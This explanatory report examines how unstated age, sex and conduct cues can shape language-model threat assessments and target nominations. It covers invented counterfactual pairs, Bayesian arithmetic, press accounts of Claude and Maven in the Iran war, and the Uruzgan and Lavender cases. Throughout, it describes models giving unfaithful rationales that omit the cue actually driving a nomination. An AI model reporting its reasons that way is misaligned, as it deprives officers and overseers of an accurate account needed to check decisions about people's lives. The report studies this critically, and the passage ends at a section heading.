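# Unstated Demographic and Behavioral Cues in Language-Model Threat Assessments

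## What does it mean for an unstated cue to drive a threat assessment?

A threat assessment is a judgment of how likely a person is to be hostile or a lawful target. Soldiers, police officers and intelligence analysts make these judgments, some now with the help of large language models. The model gives its assessment as a label, a score or a place in a ranking, usually with reasons. An unstated cue is a detail in the model's input that measurably changes the assessment but that the model does not cite as a reason. It might be a person's apparent age, sex or ethnicity, or their name, style of dress or habit of going out at night. Researchers also call this an unverbalized bias. Most experiments on it come from civilian work such as hiring, lending and police dispatch, and how well each one's results apply to military use has to be judged separately.

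### One pair of summaries

Take an invented case. An analyst gives a model a short intelligence summary and asks whether to nominate the person in it, that is, to propose the person for review as a target. (A target nomination comes before any decision to strike.) The summary reads:

> The subject is a man of about 25 who rents a room above a repair shop. In the past month, his phone exchanged eleven calls with a known weapons courier's number. He also made two overnight trips to a border town.

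The model nominates the man, with this explanation: "The subject is in frequent contact with a weapons courier and has twice traveled to a border area within a month. This pattern is consistent with smuggling." The analyst then replaces "a man of about 25" with "a woman of about 60", changes nothing else, and asks again. This time the model does not nominate the subject, and its explanation is that the calls and trips could be related to family or trade.

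A cue is anything in the summary that could change the model's answer. The calls, the trips and the rented room are all cues. A cue is behavioral if it describes what the person does, as the calls do, and demographic if it signals who the person is, as "a man of about 25" does. (The armed forces' label "military-age male" fits this man and describes only his age and sex.) Two inputs that are identical except for one cue form a counterfactual pair, so called because one input describes a case that did not happen, such as the same calls and trips made by somebody else. If the model gives the two inputs different answers, the pair is discordant.

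This particular pair is a little crude because the swapped phrase changes both age and sex. If the answers differ, the description as a whole mattered, but the analyst can't tell whether age or sex caused the difference without also testing a man of about 60 and a woman of about 25. A single pair with different answers is also weak evidence, since language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two tries. The analyst would have to run each version many times. If the gap persisted, the model would have a bias in the researchers' sense, a systematic shift in answers caused by a cue. Whether the shift is wrong is a separate question, since someone could defend it by arguing that young men smuggle weapons more often than women of 60 do.

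### What the reasons leave out

The two sentences about the courier and the border are the rationale, the written justification that the reader sees with the answer. Many current models also write a chain of thought, working text that comes before the answer and may or may not be displayed. The two texts can differ. In the invented case, the chain of thought might include the line "young male, fits the profile of a runner" while the rationale mentions only the calls and the trips, or neither text might mention age at all. Either way, an officer who receives only the nomination and its rationale reads the same two sentences.

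A rationale is faithful when it reports what moved the answer. The man's rationale is unfaithful even though everything in it is true. The calls and trips took place, and an analyst ought to weigh both. They may also have influenced the answer, since without them the model might have nominated nobody. But they were not enough on their own, or the model would have nominated the woman too. A faithful rationale would have said that the calls and trips look like smuggling when a man of about 25 makes them. Just mentioning his age and sex would not make the rationale faithful. If it had opened with "The subject, a man of about 25, is in frequent contact with a weapons courier", it would have contained the cue without citing it as a reason, so the cue would still be unstated.

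The man's rationale alone cannot show whether his age or sex affected the model's answer. Let *E* be the evidence that the two summaries share and *d* the description of the person, so that the model's answer is a function of both, *f*(*E*, *d*). The rationale attributes the answer "nominate" to *E*. To check this, one has to hold *E* fixed, change *d*, and see whether *f* changes. A single rationale comes from a single value of *d*, so it is equally consistent with a model that ignores age and sex and one that would not have nominated the woman.

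The usual ways of checking a document do not help, because each cited fact matches the file and is relevant. The reviewer would also need the model's answer about the woman for comparison. In a workflow that passes along only nominations, the reviewer would not see that answer even by chance, because the model produces no document for a person it does not nominate.

### Where language models enter targeting work

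Intelligence agencies employ people called targeters, whose work starts well before any weapon is involved. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, divides this work into finding and fixing. Finding means identifying a person, account, facility or vehicle and learning enough to know why it matters. Fixing means determining where it is at a particular time. Anthropic argues that the time and money this work takes, more than secrecy, have protected many people from scrutiny.

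Language models can do parts of that work. A model might condense raw reports about the invented 25-year-old man into a summary and identify accounts on different platforms as his. It might also sort him into a category such as "target" or "associate", rank him against others in that category, and draft the paragraph that justifies his place on the list.

A cue could act at any of these points, and an early effect would be hard to spot later. Suppose the raw reports state that both border trips were for a cousin's wedding, but the summarizing model keeps this detail only for the woman. Every later step then uses different evidence for the two people. Even if the ranking model ignored age and sex and its rationale accurately reflected the summary, the man would still rank higher. This is an inference from how the steps fit together, and nobody has observed it in a military system. In Harding's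 March 2026 press article *AI at war in Iran*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, describes a similar problem in which a model makes up a small fact while condensing a security briefing, and other AI tools then repeat and amplify it.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The fullest public record of language models in targeting comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. US planners worked with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and command platform. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*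 (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

Officials have said on the record that Claude had a part in this. In March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026), which implies that the work had been running on them.

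Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven rest on press reports, most of them from unnamed sources. Capital Brief relays the Washington Post's account that Claude sat within Maven while the system supplied real-time targeting and target prioritization. Kane and Chaudhry, who link to the Post, go further and write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Harding writes that Claude processes and summarizes intelligence from the field and generates targets. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that officers asked Claude for advice on targeting decisions. These descriptions match the tasks of summarizing and ranking fairly well. They are vague about sorting individuals and even vaguer about written justifications, where the closest description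 is Kane and Chaudhry's phrase "articulate recommendations complete with precise coordinates and prioritized targets".

It is also unclear which model was responsible. In a sworn statement in June, Stanley wrote that a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had enabled US forces to send 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and listed "report synthesis and generation" among its uses. Fields (2026) notes in *Pentagon AI chief* that the administration submitted the statement as evidence in a lawsuit over an xAI data center, which gave the administration a reason to make Grok look indispensable. Both models may have contributed.

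The Pentagon has since replaced Claude, having designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models (ones that anyone can download), had taken over (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The date of the switch is uncertain. BBC sources cited in hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) said Claude was analyzing data as late as the end of September, though perhaps on systems other than the Maven ones that Michael had in mind. Either way, a test of whether an unstated cue drove Claude's assessments would not show whether it drives those of the models that replaced it.

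Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the public in March that a human always decides what to strike and when, and Sankar denied in October that AI picks the targets. Both statements are consistent with the press accounts, since a model can propose and rank targets while a person approves them. But the person's decision then depends heavily on the information they have. Sankar also said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike, although he was describing planning, and other people may examine each target before or after. Kane and Chaudhry worry that fluent recommendations make operators more likely to defer to them. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster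 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The most disputed strike of the war hit a school in Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and the role of AI remains unresolved. The inquiry will concern a building, and it is unknown whether anyone's age, sex or habits influenced the nomination of a target in Iran.

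### Anthropic's test of models as targeters

The September 2026 study by Anthropic measures some of the same tasks directly in simulation. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, had a model write social media content for invented people across WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The material came from two fictional protest movements, one set in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The team divided it into 200 tasks, of which 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard, depending on factors such as the number of accounts and how weak the evidence linking them was.

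In each task, the model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, then sort the people into targets with access to useful information, close associates who might be indirectly useful, and background. "Target" here means someone worth watching, which is very different from someone an army may lawfully attack. Anthropic cautions that its targeting tests do not closely emulate locating people on a battlefield in near-real time.

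Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did best on both account linking and sorting people. On account linking, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 roughly matched the leaders on easy and medium tasks but fell behind on hard ones. Scores for sorting people were closer, with Kimi K3 in the middle alongside two other Claude models. Anthropic treats the results as only suggestive of differences between models because the synthetic posts were repetitive and unnatural.

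The median file held about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need about 2.5 hours to read that much and far longer to analyze it, while Mythos Preview completed its assessment in about 11 minutes on average. A reviewer who wanted to catch an unstated cue by comparing the model's rationale with the whole file would still need those 2.5 hours, and so would lose the reading time that the model had saved.

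A separate part of the study, on locating people from their tweets, shows how little a model needs to pick up on who someone is. At least one model reliably placed 135 real users within a kilometer of home. Most of them had named a dormitory, a street or a venue, but for the 17 who had not, dialect, slang, local events and sports teams were enough. In another case, two models took a surname from a memorial post for a user's grandmother and searched genealogy records with it. They found the right metropolitan area for the family but missed the user's home by about 90 kilometers. The models treated names and ways of speaking as evidence without being told to, but the task was geography, and these results do not show that either would alter a threat assessment.

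The sorting test measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged people who were targets) and recall (the share of targets the model flagged): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a file has 20 targets and a model flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly, it has wrongly flagged four people and missed four targets, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. F1 would still be 0.8 if all four wrongly flagged people were young men and all four missed targets were older women. The score also doesn't reflect the reasons a model gives. To find out whether age or sex affected the sorting, Anthropic would have had to run each file again with a persona's age or sex changed, and then look at which reasons the model wrote down.

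## Which cues are at stake, and how have people used them?

The invented summary of the man above the repair shop states his age and sex. A real file may state neither, and whoever reads it will often infer them from other details. It helps to sort the cues in a threat assessment into three groups: stated demographics, features that imply demographics, and conduct.

Stated demographics are a person's age, sex, ethnicity or religion, given explicitly. Features that imply them include names, dress, dialect, home district and place of worship. For example, a note about which mosque the subject visits on Fridays reveals the subject's religion even if the file never mentions it. Conduct is what the person does, such as changing phones, loitering, traveling in convoy, digging beside a road or gathering with others.

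These groups overlap. Praying is conduct, but it also implies a religion. Ordinary conduct can be a proxy for age and sex when young men do it more often than other people. In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 200 are young men. In a given month, a quarter of the young men (50 people) and 5% of everyone else (40 people) change phones. Young men are then a fifth of the town but more than half of the people with new phones. A model that raises its threat score for a new phone will raise it for young men five times as often as for everyone else, even if it is never given anyone's age. The swap from "a man of about 25" to "a woman of about 60" would not expose this, because both versions of the file include the new phone.

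Machine-learning researchers call such a stand-in a proxy, an indirect measure used when a direct one is missing, as a postcode might be for income. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, are most worried about developers who use age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status. They also note that AI systems pick up patterns their developers are unlikely to notice, so a system can reproduce a stereotype even after someone has removed the sensitive fields from its training data. The phone example shows one way this could happen. The next section discusses whether a young man's new phone is still fair evidence against him.

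### The military-age male

Soldiers combined these cues long before they had software to help. *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, by Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Colin Powell's memoir of Vietnam, where American troops used the abbreviation MAM for "military-age male". If a helicopter crew spotted a peasant in black pajamas who looked remotely suspicious, the pilot fired in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took the movement as a sign of hostile intent and fired at him. His age, sex and dress made him a suspect, and the movement the crew treated as hostile was a reaction to their own gunfire.

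Military doctrine does not define the term, according to Zenko, and the ages it covers have varied widely. In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require a biometric scan of any "fighting-age male", meaning any male aged 15 to 70.

The label mattered more once American forces began to strike people they could not name. Zenko dates these "signature strikes" to early 2008, when the Bush administration stopped requiring operators in Pakistan to confirm a militant leader's identity before attacking. They could now hit a convoy that had the characteristics of Al Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians to be low. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whom Zenko cites, the CIA's deputy director explained the practice to President Obama by saying that there were "a lot of military-age males down there", men associated with terrorist activity,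 whose identities the agency didn't necessarily know. Obama objected at first, then let the strikes continue in Pakistan and authorized them in Yemen in 2012. The strikes were officially based on patterns of conduct, but the deputy director's description began with age and sex.

An earlier strike in Yemen comes close to being a real-life counterfactual pair. In November 2002, a CIA drone followed two cars carrying the Al Qaeda planner Abu Ali al-Harithi and his companions, with the men in one car and the women in the other. The drone destroyed the men's car, killing al-Harithi and five others, at least one of whom the CIA had not known was there. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," an unnamed official said. The CIA would have treated women in the car as bystanders, but it did not treat unidentified men that way.

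In 2012, the New York Times reported, citing several administration officials, that the administration applied the same presumption when counting the dead. ProPublica, which examined the story a week later, quotes it as saying that the administration's method "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless intelligence proves them innocent after their deaths. An official who spoke to ProPublica anonymously confirmed a narrower version, in which the US assumes that all fighting-age males in a house are involved if it knows that people there are building explosives or plotting an attack. The following year, the White House denied the broad version in a fact sheet, stating that not all military-aged males near a target "are deemed to be combatants" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2013). The denial is compatible with the anonymous official's account, which covers only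 houses where the US knows of such activity and not the whole strike zone.

Under a counting rule like the one the Times described, mistakes would also be missing from the casualty figures, because a dead farmer would be counted as a combatant by default. Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, claimed in June 2011 that there had not been a single collateral death for nearly a year, and the Times linked that claim to the counting method.

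### The Uruzgan strike

The most detailed record of people using these cues comes from the morning of February 21, 2010, when American helicopters destroyed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The attack killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). All the passengers were civilians. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* lists among them men hoping to find work in Iran, students, shopkeepers, and parents taking children to see relatives.

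The official transcript of the cockpit talk and radio traffic became public through a Freedom of Information Act request, and the Los Angeles Times published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011). Two close readings are *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) and *Under Afghan Skies (3)* (Geographical Imaginations), the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction from the investigation file.

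A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The drone's pilot spoke by radio to an air controller in Afghanistan, who sat beside the commander of a Special Forces team searching a village. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were massing to attack that team. Holder notes that only the vehicles' presence in the area connected them to those messages. Even so, the controller said before the drone arrived that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to engage.

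At first the drone crew spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". At 5:34 a.m. they read out a message from the screeners about a possible weapon on "the MAM" in the back of a truck. From then on, Gregory finds, they routinely used that term. Two minutes later the screeners reported a child. The crew did not believe it. The pilot asked why the screeners hadn't written "possible child", and then added the word himself when he passed the message on.

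| Time | Speaker | Description of the children |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36 a.m. | Screeners, to the crew | "at least one child" |
| 5:38 | Screeners, to the crew | "two children" |
| 5:38 | Pilot, to the controller | "two possible children" |
| 7:38 | Pilot, to the controller | "two possible children", with 21 MAMs and no females |
| 7:38 | Pilot, after the controller asks whether they are teenagers or toddlers | "potential adolescents", in their early teens |
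| 7:39 | Screeners, as relayed by the crew | "Adolescents" |
| About 7:40 | Pilot, to the controller | "Only one adolescent" |

The controller answered that "12-13 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous". He later told investigators that a military-age male could be as young as 13. As Holder observes, nothing in the scene on the ground changed during those two minutes at 7:38, though the words used to describe it did. The count of "no females" was also wrong, and at one point the observers had described men wearing jewelry "like a girl".

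Other cues were also read as signs of a threat. The infrared picture showed cold patches on some passengers' chests, and the pilot suggested that the men were hiding weapons under their traditional clothing, so not seeing a weapon became a reason to suspect one. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, a crew member treated it as a Taliban habit. The controller thought that anyone with a vehicle in such a poor area was either Taliban or had Taliban support. The vehicles were judged to be attacking when they drove toward the village and "flanking" when they turned west, away from it. When an investigator asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, he replied that it could have traveled north.

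Others interpreted the same video differently. The screeners wrote to the crew that the vehicles were too far from American forces to be flanking them, but that message never reached the controller. A military lawyer at Kandahar saw no sign of hostile intent, and reasoned that anyone recognizable as a child on such a poor picture must be fairly young. Brightly colored clothing worked in the passengers' favor, but too late. The helicopter crew took it to indicate women and children and stopped firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

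The intercepted messages gave the crew a reason for alarm that had nothing to do with anyone's age or clothes, and the pilot told investigators that reporting a possible flanking move was the "most conservative call" because it protected the soldiers on the ground. Holder doesn't think anyone knowingly mislabeled children. Holder thinks the crew were looking for grounds that would make a strike permissible, which gave them an incentive to interpret what they saw accordingly. Holder also cautions that this is a single case with no comparable record. Nobody can test whether the strike would still have happened if the word "children" had been left in place. The closest evidence is the judgment of Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, that the screeners' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on.

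McHale found no breach of the rules of engagement, but he wrote that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also recommended that the military stop using the term MAM, because it "has come to presume hostility". Senior Special Forces officers objected, but General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, sided with McHale. According to Geographical Imaginations, the journalist Nick Turse found the term still in use in 2013.

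Much of this is known only because the transcript includes the crew's private conversation as well as their radio calls. The crew scoffed to each other at the report of a child, but the controller heard only the word "possible". An officer who reads a model's rationale without its chain of thought is in the same position.

### Lavender

In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used Lavender, a program developed in 2020, to give Palestinians percentage scores for how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 first reported the program's existence. Three people familiar with the IDF's systems later told the Washington Post, whose article the NZ Herald republished, that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently switching addresses and phone numbers, or being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

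Age and sex are not on that list, although the sources may not have named every factor. Two of the listed behaviors, changing phones and changing addresses, can stand in for something else. Militants do both to avoid being found, but many other people also do both in a war that drives families from their homes.

One of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only corroboration required for a Lavender prediction was that the target was male. The IDF had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction, and two people said that it cut this to one at the start of the war. Another source, a soldier, said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all.

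Such a check could do little to correct errors. Suppose a program flags 100 people and is wrong about 17 men and three women. Checking for sex removes the three women. The 17 men remain flagged, now with a confirmation that contains no information about what they have done.

The IDF called claims that its use of AI endangers lives "off the mark" and said the tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on any recommendation and that the tools do not make decisions autonomously. The soldiers' accounts, however, concern how closely people followed this procedure in the early days of the war. It is unclear from the public evidence how common the shortcuts were.

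Press accounts describe Lavender as a machine-learning program that outputs a score, and it is not known to be a language model. It is therefore evidence about which cues a military has fed to software and how officers checked the results, but not about how a model like Claude or Grok reads a file. One detail is still relevant to written reasons. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that went to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A former senior official said, "Everything was treated as the same."

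### How these associations could reach a language model

Training text is one route by which these cues could come to influence a model's threat assessments. A language model learns to predict the next words in a very large body of writing, including news coverage of drone strikes, and it absorbs whatever associations make those predictions accurate. The Intercept (2014) criticized media outlets for continuing to describe unidentified victims as "militants" two years after the Times had reported on the counting method. If most articles about unnamed men killed in a strike call them militants, predicting those articles accurately means expecting that word, even where the articles were wrong about the men. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has traced a particular threat assessment back to such coverage.

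The evidence on religion is more direct. Fereidooni (2025), in *A Survey of Large Language Model Use and Its Technical Limitations*, cites a 2021 paper by Abid, Farooqi and Zou in which a language model associated Muslims with violence at a higher rate. Fereidooni argues that in surveillance work this would lead to misidentified threats and fatal errors, but doesn't demonstrate it, and the model behind the 2021 result is several generations old. This report later covers experiments that ask newer models to make threat decisions.

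A military can also train a model on its own material. Fereidooni points to one that the Israeli military developed from large quantities of intercepted Palestinian communications. Unlike Lavender, it is a language model. Such material may be accurate and still be slanted. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a force that has watched certain places or groups more closely than others. It will have found more targets among them, so an accurate record of its targets will make them look more dangerous than they would if the force had watched everyone equally closely.

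Cues can also enter an assessment through the wording of the reports a model reads, even if the model itself has no flaw. A model summarizing the Uruzgan radio traffic for a commander at 7:41 that morning would have received "MAMs", "only one adolescent" and a discussion of whether the vehicles were flanking, but not the screeners' objection, which stayed in a separate chat window. Even a scrupulously neutral summary would have described a group of fighting men maneuvering toward a fight. In later guidance, the US Army warned its own people that words like "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent.

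This complicates the swap test, because changing the subject's stated age and sex leaves the word "flanking" in the report. To find out whether the reporter's vocabulary changes the model's answer, a tester would have to write a second version that replaces "flanking" with "driving west" and "MAM" with "man".

The last way a cue can enter is through the operator's instructions to the model, which often include the categories it must use. If they tell it to report the number of military-aged males (MAMs), females and children in each vehicle, the format the drone crew used at 7:38, the model must class every man in the video as a MAM before it has assessed anyone. It would also have to decide the minimum age for the category, which Americans in Afghanistan gave as either 13 or 15. The label alone might lead the model to presume that every MAM is a possible combatant. If the instructions stated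 that presumption, a lawyer could read it and strike it out, but the label gives the lawyer no such sentence to object to.

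## Is a person's age, sex or conduct not legitimate evidence?

Someone defending the model that nominated the man above the repair shop could point out that most fighters in wars are young men, so an analyst who ignored age and sex would make worse predictions about who is likely to fight. Knowing age also protects people. A model barred from considering it would have to treat a toddler in a truck the same way as the driver, and the reports of children in the Uruzgan convoy were among the best evidence that it was harmless.

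### How much the cue is worth

In an invented town of 10,000 people, 100 are fighters, so a resident picked at random has a 1% chance of being one. Of the 100 fighters, 95 are among the town's 2,500 men of fighting age. A man of fighting age therefore has a 3.8% chance of being a fighter, which is 57 times the chance for anyone else (five in 7,500, or about 0.07%).

This difference can justify different answers to the same evidence. The odds that someone in a group is a fighter are the number of fighters compared with the number of non-fighters. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, evidence that is 100 times as common among fighters as among non-fighters multiplies those odds by 100. Suppose this is true of calls with a weapons courier, for men and women alike. The calls raise the odds for a man of fighting age from 95 to 2,405 to 9,500 to 2,405, a probability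 of about 80%. They raise the odds for a woman of 60 who is typical of the other residents from 5 to 7,495 to 500 to 7,495, or about 6%. A model that nominated him and not her could be reasoning correctly. Stronger evidence would shrink the gap. If the evidence were 10,000 times as common among fighters, his probability would be above 99% and hers would be about 87%.

Without the calls, age and sex are weak evidence. A model that flagged every man of fighting age would be wrong about 2,405 of the 2,500 (96%). Adding conduct helps. If 30% of the 95 fighters and 5% of the other men of fighting age often go out late at night, that is about 28 fighters and 120 other men, so a man with this habit has roughly a 19% chance of being a fighter.

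| Group in the invented town | People | Fighters | Chance that a member is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Everyone except men of fighting age | 7,500 | 5 | 0.07% |
| Men of fighting age | 2,500 | 95 | 3.8% |
| Men of fighting age who often go out at night | about 148 | about 28 | 19% |

A reader who sees "young male, frequently out at night" may think the man is much more likely to be a fighter than the actual one chance in five. Fighters are six times as likely as other men to be out often at night, but the town has 25 other men of fighting age for every fighter, so most of the men out at night are bakers, watchmen and people visiting friends.

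In a real town, the 30% and the 5% would be the least reliable numbers. Nobody has a list of the fighters, so a force has to estimate the rates from people it has already classed as fighters. A rule that counts dead men as combatants by default, like the one the New York Times attributed to the Obama administration, would corrupt those estimates. If strikes killed 40 men, ten of them fighters, and the force recorded all 40 as fighters, its records would mostly describe how ordinary men live. Anyone using them to learn how fighters behave would mistake common habits for warning signs.

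### Counting age twice

Using conduct as evidence can also count a person's age and sex twice. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a quarter of the town's men of fighting age and 5% of everyone else change phones in a given month. Suppose also that fighters change phones exactly as often as other people of their age and sex. A man of fighting age then has a 3.8% chance of being a fighter whether or not he has changed phones.

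A new phone looks like evidence when an analyst compares all fighters with all non-fighters. About 24% of fighters have one, but only 10% of non-fighters do, because most fighters are young men and most non-fighters are not. If the analyst doesn't know the subject's age or sex, the phone is fair evidence, because it makes the subject more likely to be a young man. The mistake is to count the phone as well as age and sex. Being a man of fighting age multiplies the odds by 3.9 (95% of fighters are such men, against 24% of non-fighters). If the analyst then multiplies by another 2.4 for the phone, the estimated probability that the subject is a fighter is almost 9%, more than double the correct figure. With three habits of this kind, the estimate would be 36%, even though none of them separates fighters from other young men.

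Experiments would be needed to find out whether language models make this mistake. It would be hard to spot in a model's rationale, where a new phone, late nights and time spent with other young men would look like three independent pieces of evidence.

### What makes a person a lawful target

Even a correct probability does not determine whether attacking the man is lawful. Under the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law (IHL), people become lawful targets because of their status or conduct. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an August 2025 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains how the rules apply to AI. The principle of distinction requires warring parties to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives. In a war between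 states, members of the enemy's armed forces are generally combatants. In a war against an armed group, combatant status does not exist in the strict sense, and the lawful targets are people who take a direct part in hostilities or whose function in the group shows that they belong to it.

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance that sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, kill or injure protected people, or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be designed to help one side at the expense of another. On the ICRC's reading, smuggling weapons outside a specific military operation usually does not qualify. The man above the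 repair shop could therefore be a smuggler, as the model's assessment suggested, and still not be a lawful target on that basis. The United States has not accepted the guidance in full and takes a broader view of who can be attacked.

Being a man of 25 is neither a status nor conduct in this sense, but it affects the likelihood of other facts that can make him a target. SIPRI reports that experts disagree about how far a force may rely on such indirect signs. Some think that broad target profiles are hard to reconcile with the need to assess each person individually. Others say that IHL leaves the parties wide discretion in drawing up profiles, and no rule explicitly forbids using identity markers to recognize combatants. SIPRI itself considers a criterion outside that discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors. A profile consisting only of "man of fighting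 age" would meet that description in the invented town, because it would foreseeably be wrong 96 times in 100.

Additional Protocol I provides that, in case of doubt, a person shall be considered a civilian. The United States never ratified the treaty, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised that passage to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The manual is department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. Neither the treaty nor the manual sets a percentage at which doubt ends, but it would be hard to argue that 3.8% or 19% is enough.

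The presumption also matters for people near a target. Under the principle of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. At the town's average rate, a building with 50 men of fighting age would hold about two fighters. If a model classed all 50 as possible combatants and left them out of its civilian count, the commander would see an estimate that omitted about 48 civilians.

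Those who plan or decide on attacks must also do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must take constant care to spare civilians. SIPRI argues that an officer breaches the duty of precaution by acting on a biased system's flawed recommendation without considering possible bias and without taking further steps to verify the target. Negligence can be enough, without proof that the officer intended harm. Shoker and Dorsey add in *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 essay, that when a force has tools that make extra precautions feasible, its lawyers can hold it to a higher standard. Changing the age in a file and running the model again takes little effort, which is a reason to count such a check among the feasible precautions, although no court has ruled on this.

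The rule that comes closest to naming bias is the prohibition on adverse distinction, which forbids discrimination by race, religion, sex and similar criteria. SIPRI gives four conditions for an unlawful distinction:

- the person is treated unfavorably
- someone in a relevantly similar situation is treated better
- the difference rests on a characteristic such as age, race or gender
- it has no objective and reasonable justification

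The invented counterfactual pair seems to meet the first three, since the 60-year-old woman has the same calls and trips as the man. A defender would answer the fourth with the figures of 80% and 6%. Whether the rule covers targeting is also unsettled. It certainly protects people in a party's hands, such as prisoners, and some states and experts would extend it to attacks.

### Irrelevant, overweighted or hidden

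A person who objects to a model's use of age or sex may mean that the cue is irrelevant, that it gets too much weight, or that its use is not disclosed. People often conflate these complaints, but each needs different evidence.

A cue is irrelevant if it is as common among fighters as among comparable people who do not fight. A young man's new phone is irrelevant in the invented town, but his sex is relevant in a war fought mostly by men. A counterfactual pair cannot show whether a cue is relevant, because it shows only how the model behaves, not who the fighters are.

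A model can still give a relevant cue too much weight. Running a pair many times can show how far the cue moves the model's answer, but judging whether that is too far requires figures like those for the town, which would be uncertain in a real war. It also depends on how the answer will be used. An intelligence agency might reasonably use a 19% chance to decide whose phone records to examine, but that would be an indefensible reason to strike. A nomination falls between these uses, and how much it matters depends on how much checking follows.

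A tester can show that a cue is hidden using only a discordant pair and the model's written reasons, without knowing how many young men are fighters. The complaint can be fair even when the model's answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a young man who goes out at night the correct 19%, but its rationale cites only the nights out. An officer who thinks the 19% reflects the habit alone might raise it because the subject is a young man. Using the town's figures, the officer would arrive at 48%. The man's age and sex would then have been counted twice, even though the model and the officer each treated them reasonably.

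Leaving a cue out of the rationale would also put other people in the process at a disadvantage. A local adviser who knew that most of the district's young men worked night shifts would have no reason to mention it if the rationale listed only calls and border trips. If the strike killed a civilian, investigators reading the file would look for the error in the calls and the trips.

An officer who can see in the summary that a man is 25 still doesn't know whether the recommendation depends on his age, and the rationale could say whether it does in a few words. A rationale that listed every influence would be long and useless, and human analysts also leave out a great deal. But a rationale could omit most influences and still name the ones that would reverse the recommendation if changed.

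### What SIPRI and the ICRC say about bias

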